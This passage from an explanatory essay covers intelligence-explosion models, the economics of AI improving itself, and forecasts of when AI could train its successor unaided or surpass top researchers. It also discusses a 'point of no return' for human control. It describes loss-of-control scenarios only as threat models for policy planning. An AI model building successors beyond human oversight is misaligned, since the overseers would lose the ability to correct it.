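AI can also ease bottlenecks by producing more of the scarce input. Computing is the most important case, because more chips also mean more AI. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three loops through which AI could improve itself.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement |
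|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 12 powers of ten |
| Chip technology | Research at companies that design chips and the machines that make them | Many months to refit factories and make the new chips | About 65% | 6 powers of ten |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work, using robots | Years to build new factories | About 80% | 5 powers of ten, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

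The last column gives estimates of how far effective computing power could rise before it reached physical limits. The chances apply only if AI has already automated the work, and they leave out regulation and war. Forethought calls all these numbers very rough. The delays could shrink as AI improves.

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Good ideas for software may run out, but doubling the number of robots roughly doubles how many new ones they can build, provided they can get the materials. If the robots also get even slightly better at building robots, each doubling takes less time than the last.

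The three loops allow three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only better programs running on existing chips. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and the three writers give it about a 75 per cent chance of accelerating once AI has automated both kinds of research. A full-stack explosion needs all three loops, and they put its chances at about 90 per cent. If the software loop is too weak, an explosion could still come later through chips and factories.

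The kinds of intelligence explosion would affect production very differently. A software explosion could take place inside a few data centres, without new mines or buildings. A full-stack explosion requires a huge expansion of industry, because that expansion is part of the feedback loop. In one scenario that the writers find fairly plausible, a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–24, held back by construction, then speeds up until capability doubles within months.

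### When output pays for research

Economists have worked out how strong such loops need to be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones.

In the 2017 model, machines gradually take over tasks from people. If some essential tasks always remain, growth can stay steady while automation continues, because the remaining tasks limit how fast output grows. If machines produce all goods, output depends only on the number and quality of machines. Growth then keeps speeding up as technology improves, although output is finite at every date. If machines also do research, output can become infinite in a finite time.

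That last outcome depends on two links. Better technology raises output, some of which people invest in more machines, and those machines do research that improves technology. Suppose 1 per cent better technology eventually supports 1.5 per cent more machines, and 1 per cent more machines supports 0.8 per cent better technology. The product of the two numbers is 1.2, so each improvement in technology leads to a larger one, and growth explodes. If the second number were 0.6, the product would be 0.9, and each improvement would be smaller than the last. The product can exceed 1 even if machines do only part of the research.

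Davidson and colleagues extend this to several kinds of research that speed one another up. Suppose that when software gets 1 per cent better, new software improvements arrive 0.7 per cent faster and new chip improvements 0.4 per cent faster. Suppose also that when chips get 1 per cent better, chip improvements arrive 0.7 per cent faster and software improvements 0.4 per cent faster. Neither field can accelerate alone, since 0.7 is less than 1. But when both are 1 per cent better, improvements in each arrive 1.1 per cent faster, so growth in both speeds up. This is why 5 per cent automation outside software made such a difference in their simulation. In general, growth accelerates only if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

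Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether the AI industry has reached such a point. They asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in researchers or chips. Their answer is the product of three numbers, which must exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so they set this at 1.
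- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by about 0.065 points, which makes this number 6.5.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much one extra index point raises the productivity of research, and nobody has measured it well.

For the loop to sustain itself, each index point therefore has to raise production by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which had risen 16 index points since February 2025. That works out at 9 per cent a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. On these numbers, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

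This conclusion is fragile. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and research effort has still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough to pass it. They also expect each new index point to help research more than the last. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the company finds this work increasingly valuable.

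### Bottlenecks inside AI research

Many objections to these models concern inputs that AI can't easily supply. The best known is a shortage of chips for experiments, and good training data may also run short. Some kinds of improvement may soon reach a limit. If software already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential speed, using the chip more efficiently can at most double that speed. An AI that was good only at this kind of work would produce a spurt of progress that soon stopped.

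Quantity may also fail to make up for quality, as in the example of infinitely many copies of GPT-2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under the usual assumptions, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems implausible. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does on those tasks. Adding copies increases only the amount of work.

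Money could run out too. AI companies pay for chips largely with investors' money, and investors want returns. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop can work within a single company, which spends its revenue on more chips even if the wider economy hardly changes. This can continue only while AI companies are a small part of the economy.

### One without the other

AI could become far more capable without raising economic output much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI research can accelerate even if only the narrow ones improve. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, because AI learns fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check. There might then be major advances in mathematics and software, and perhaps new materials, while work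 in care homes and on building sites changed little.

AI's economic effects in 2026 are still small compared with its abilities. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Executives may be slow to notice what their staff do with AI, but they would almost certainly notice explosive growth in productivity.

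Output could also accelerate without any AI designing its successor. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version of their review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. For example, if people designed a robot that could do any factory or construction job, including building copies of itself, the economy could grow very fast for years even if no one ever improved the robot.

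Today's economy runs out of workers before it runs out of things to invest in. Suppose $100 of equipment produces $33 of output a year, and $5 worth of the equipment wears out. If people reinvest a quarter of the output, the stock of equipment grows by about 3 per cent a year. If they reinvest three quarters, it grows by 20 per cent, but that rate can't last unless robots do the work, because there would soon be too few people to run the extra machines. If better designs then doubled what the equipment produced, growth would reach about 45 per cent, and the economy would double in less than two years.

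### Organisations or factories

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. But they argue that its effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by its capabilities. Two of them had earlier classed AI as a "normal" technology, along with electricity and the internet, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

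Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether regulators could change the process, and what prevents researchers from doing more of the testing in computer simulations. In their view, people can move bottlenecks, but it takes work. They also doubt that AI is as close to automating research as its scores suggest. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

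Some people reply that a sufficiently capable AI would remove the bottlenecks itself. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) begins by quoting this view, which holds that automated engineers would solve whatever problems still prevented them from automating everything else. The argument is convincing for technical problems, such as a robot's clumsy hands, but less so for a trial that has to follow patients for five years or a law that requires a human signature.

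The reply based on robots and factories is stronger, because it doesn't need existing organisations such as hospitals and banks to change. A company could build automated factories on empty land, and if those factories can build more factories, even a small start could become a large part of the world economy within a couple of decades. Only one country would need to allow this. Forethought suggests that China and the Gulf states might be especially likely places, since they have strong industry and more permissive rules.

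Even so, the factories would need land, power and permission. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and data centres are much smaller than a self-expanding industry would be. Raw materials might also become scarce, although people have so far found ways around most shortages. Nordhaus points out that computers now use about ten trillion times less energy per calculation than in the 1940s, but engineers cannot reduce the material in a bridge by anything close to that much.

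The factories would also have to make things that people want more of. If robots made cars and furniture almost free, measured growth would depend increasingly on services such as care from other people, just as cheap computing makes growth depend more on services such as haircuts. Robots could remove this limit by providing care too, if people accepted it from them.

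## Putting a date on each version

AI could become far more capable years before production speeds up, so the two need separate dates. To compare published forecasts, a reader has to know which event each forecaster is predicting, what quantity they use to predict it, what probability they give and what conditions they assume.

In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, bases this on test scores in coding and AI research, including METR's time horizons. He assumes that the trends will continue and that models will become creative enough to supply some new ideas. The forecast does not depend on economic output.

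Clark describes the event in slightly different ways. In the newsletter, the AI has to be able to build its successor. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he imagines telling a system "Make a better version of yourself" and the system doing it. If a lab had a model with this ability at the end of 2028 but still kept people involved for safety, his forecast would be right under the first wording and unproven under the second. He also expects that a smaller model might train its successor within a year or two, and a headline writer could easily mistake that for the event in his forecast.

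Clark puts the chance of an autonomous successor in 2027 at about 30 per cent, which leaves 30 per cent for 2028 and 40 per cent for later or never. If 2027 passes without one, the chance of one in 2028 is 30 out of the remaining 70, or about 43 per cent. Clark says a miss would mean that current methods have some fundamental deficiency and that people would have to invent something new to get past it.

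OpenAI's date is an internal goal. According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), Altman said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might fail completely. He gave no probability. OpenAI had also aimed to have a research "intern" by September 2026 and announced one that month, which counts in its favour, although OpenAI set its own definition of an intern.

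In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that a good rule was to expect what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months. If OpenAI's goal slipped by the same proportion, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. This estimate is very rough because Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

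### When AI might surpass the best researchers

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts two harder milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which exists once a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually everything.

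*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so they would not be proved wrong if governments agreed a long pause and 2027 passed without either event.

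Their main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making progress there 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They had also judged then that AI was advancing 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. Now they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his median date for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. (A forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to happen before or after the median date.)

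*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August forecast by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), includes a simple calculation that explains why such dates move so much. The calculation predicts when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers 2 times as fast, that this multiple minus 1 doubled every five months, and that replacing the engineers required a multiple of 20. The multiple minus 1 therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

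| Assumption changed | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| The gain doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| AI currently makes engineers only 1.2 times as fast | May 2029 |
| Replacing engineers requires a speed-up of 32 times | September 2028 |

Each of these alternatives comes from a figure in the August post. The 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study, though METR thought the results were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

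In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. The simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up. The median was later when they also required a smaller speed-up in May 2026. Most of the methods rely on figures from or about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

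Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking much of that evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the more alarmed forecasters, asking for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. He finds that, at OpenAI, the length of real tasks AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is better evidence against a 2027 date than weak economic growth would be, because it concerns the ability being forecast. However, the data cover only a few months and include little or nothing from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up.

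Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and thinks some people are overreacting. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts had. That supports taking early dates seriously, but although an unexpected acceleration makes most older forecasts look too slow, it doesn't show that the new ones are right.

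Anthropic's forecast has one of the earliest dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 statement that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, but Anthropic's definition doesn't cover whether it would build a successor.

### How the 2027 forecast moved

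Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year for an intelligence explosion, while his median was later. If 2027 has a 20 per cent chance and every later year has a smaller one, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80 per cent chance that the explosion won't happen then. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, newspapers wrongly reported that the group was confident about the date.

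Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In 2018, by his own rough reconstruction, his median date for AI as capable as people was about 2070. In 2021 his median was 2029, and at the end of 2022 it was 2027. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports that the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave typical dates of May 2031 for an AI that codes almost autonomously and July 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's personal median for the coding AI was then late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and the August update moved it to November 2027.

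Forecasters are right to change their dates in response to evidence, but these changes are so large that a median quoted without its range is misleading. In August, Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance of the automated coder by June 2027, 50 per cent by January 2030 and 90 per cent by October 2070.

Newspapers can also misreport how far a forecast has moved. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) states that the AI Futures Project pulled its timeline forward by five months. That figure measures how far the speed-up from AI was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland's own date moved by about three years.

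### Production, Kurzweil and Vinge

Forecasts of explosive production cover a much wider range, from Bayesian Investor's 2040 to after 2100 in the model Coey cites. They use different thresholds and different assumptions about how soon machines will replace workers. The executives who expected AI to raise productivity only slightly over three years could be right even if Bayesian Investor is right about 2040.

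Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, but in *The Singularity Is Near* he expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Clark's forecast doesn't contradict Kurzweil's, even though Kurzweil's date is 17 years later, because Kurzweil would not count the first autonomous successor as the singularity.

In 1993, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for decades, and a prediction can't be proved wrong if its deadline keeps moving.

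The thirty years ended in 2023. Nobody had built a superhuman intelligence by then, but Vinge had predicted only that people would have the means to build one. Whether they did is debatable, since researchers had language models and large numbers of chips but still had to improve both. Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005. The later end of his range has not passed yet, and if Lifland and colleagues are right, superhuman AI will arrive about three years before it.

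### The forecasts side by side

| What would happen | Forecaster | Date | Probability or basis | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI can train its successor alone | Clark, 2026 | End of 2028 | About 60% | Trends continue and AI gets more creative |
| An automated AI researcher | OpenAI, 2025 | March 2028 | A company goal | OpenAI's research succeeds |
| AI replaces the best AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | During 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
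| AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything | Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Before 2028 | 35–65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Superhuman AI | Sentinel, 2026 | About 2028 | Group forecast | Depends on what counts as superhuman |
| AI matches Nobel winners in most fields | Anthropic, 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Company expectation | Rapid progress continues |
| World output grows by at least 30% a year | Bayesian Investor, 2026 | By 2040 | Author's forecast | Automation removes most weak links |
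| Output goes to infinity | Roodman, 2020 | 2047 | Median; 95% range of 16 years either way | The long-run curve still holds |
| Growth passes 20% a year | Nordhaus, 2017 | About 2100 | Extrapolation | The trend in capital's share continues |
| Human intelligence expands profoundly | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 | Extrapolation | Information technology keeps growing exponentially |
| Superhuman intelligence | Vinge, 1993 | 2005–2030 | Would be surprised otherwise | Computers keep improving |

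### One future with several singularity dates

Suppose an AI builds a more capable successor without human help in the middle of 2028. On a short path, superhuman AI follows six months later. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes roughly this kind of speed-up, in which years of progress take months. On a long path, superhuman AI follows three years later, which is about the gap between the automated coder and superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model.

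Suppose world output first doubles within a single year either five or 20 years after superhuman AI. The lag would be five years if automated factories spread quickly, and 20 if it takes that long for companies to build them and for people to accept them. All these numbers are assumptions.

| Event | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| AI builds a better successor alone | mid-2028 | mid-2028 |
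| Superhuman AI | early 2029 | mid-2031 |
| Output doubles in a year, after a short lag | early 2034 | mid-2036 |
| Output doubles in a year, after a long lag | early 2049 | mid-2051 |

In the future with a short path and a long lag, someone who uses the event definition would date the singularity to 2028, Vinge would date it to 2029, and someone waiting for output to double in a year would date it to 2049. All three could agree about everything that happened in those 21 years. Altman, who wrote in 2025 that the takeoff had started, could give an even earlier date.

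In this example, changing the path moves the later dates by two and a half years, while changing the definition can move them by more than 20 years. Two people who disagree about whether the singularity will come in 2028 or 2049 should therefore compare their definitions before arguing about the speed of AI progress.

### Errors in using the dates

The first error is to read Clark's 60 per cent as the chance of economic upheaval by 2028. Suppose an autonomous successor has a 60 per cent chance of leading to superhuman AI within three years, and superhuman AI then has a 30 per cent chance of making output double in a year within five more. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent, and it could take until late 2036. Only the first 0.6 comes from Clark, and the other two figures are illustrative. Output could also grow that fast for some other reason, but his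 forecast does not cover that either.

The opposite error is to treat weak output growth as evidence that AI isn't improving. Even if the short path were right, the economy could be growing by only 3 per cent in 2030, a year after superhuman AI arrived. Weak growth would count against a forecast that AI had already transformed the economy, but Clark's forecast is about whether a frontier model can train its successor. Naam's evidence about long tasks is much more relevant to that.

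An exact day is usually unjustified because AI may take over research gradually. If AI's share of a lab's work rose from 50 to 99 per cent over 18 months, people could defend almost any date in that period. Likewise, thezvi says recursive self-improvement doesn't start at "8:52am on a Tuesday", though he still finds it useful to ask when it has clearly begun. The lab could publish the range of dates and AI's share of the work on each date.

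### The last date for action

In Kokotajlo's view, the date of an event matters less than the last date on which people can influence it. thezvi calls this the "Point of No Return" and distinguishes it from the date when AI gains a particular ability and the date when it affects the physical world. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo estimated in 2020 that there was about a 50 per cent chance of the point of no return coming by 2030.

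The last date to start work on a policy is the date it must be in force minus the time it takes to prepare. Suppose a law must be in force before the first autonomous successor and takes two years to pass and put into practice. If the successor arrives in mid-2028, legislators had to start by mid-2026, when the economy looked ordinary and no AI had built a better one on its own. If the law only has to be in force before superhuman AI arrives on the long path, they can start as late as mid-2029.

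The GovAI paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that once AI could do research at expert level, a developer might run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that a year of advances could then happen in weeks. If a year of progress took four weeks, more than six years of progress would occur while a regulator took six months to respond.

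This argument depends on rapid progress. The same authors accept that shortages of computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns could prevent such an explosion. If progress were slow, governments might have years to respond after seeing the first autonomous successor. An early pause that proved unnecessary would also delay medicines and other benefits. GovAI therefore recommends preparing ways to slow development before deciding whether to use them. It wants companies to report how much of their research AI does, and governments to develop methods for checking that everyone keeps to an agreement.

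Claims about a last date for action also need a definition. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, and Lifland worries that people may lose control of their future within three to 12 months. An OpenAI employee known as roon, quoted by thezvi, complained that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. A forecaster could make such a claim easier to judge by naming something people can do now but could not after the date, such as shutting down a particular system.

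Different decisions depend on different dates. An investor choosing where to build factories needs forecasts of production, while someone training for a job needs to know when AI will do that job, which may not match any date in the table. For researchers trying to make AI behave as intended, the first autonomous successor matters even if it is only slightly better than its builder. In Clark's example, a method starts out 99.9 per cent accurate. If its errors compound each time an AI builds another, accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and 61 per cent after 500.

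The best date to plan for also depends on how much harm being late would do. Someone who prepares for the median date has a 50 per cent chance of being too late. A government might accept that risk when preparing a new tax form, but not when preparing for a loss of control of AI. In August, Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, but a government that would accept only a 10 per cent chance of being late would have needed to be ready by June 2027.

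Planning only for the earliest date would also be a mistake. thezvi argues that a plan should work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and still have a fallback if it doesn't. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy from the research organisation RAND that follows much the same reasoning. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open. RAND's proposals include monitoring the most advanced AI at home and abroad, developing technology to verify possible agreements, and writing emergency plans. A government could start all of these without first choosing a date for the singularity.
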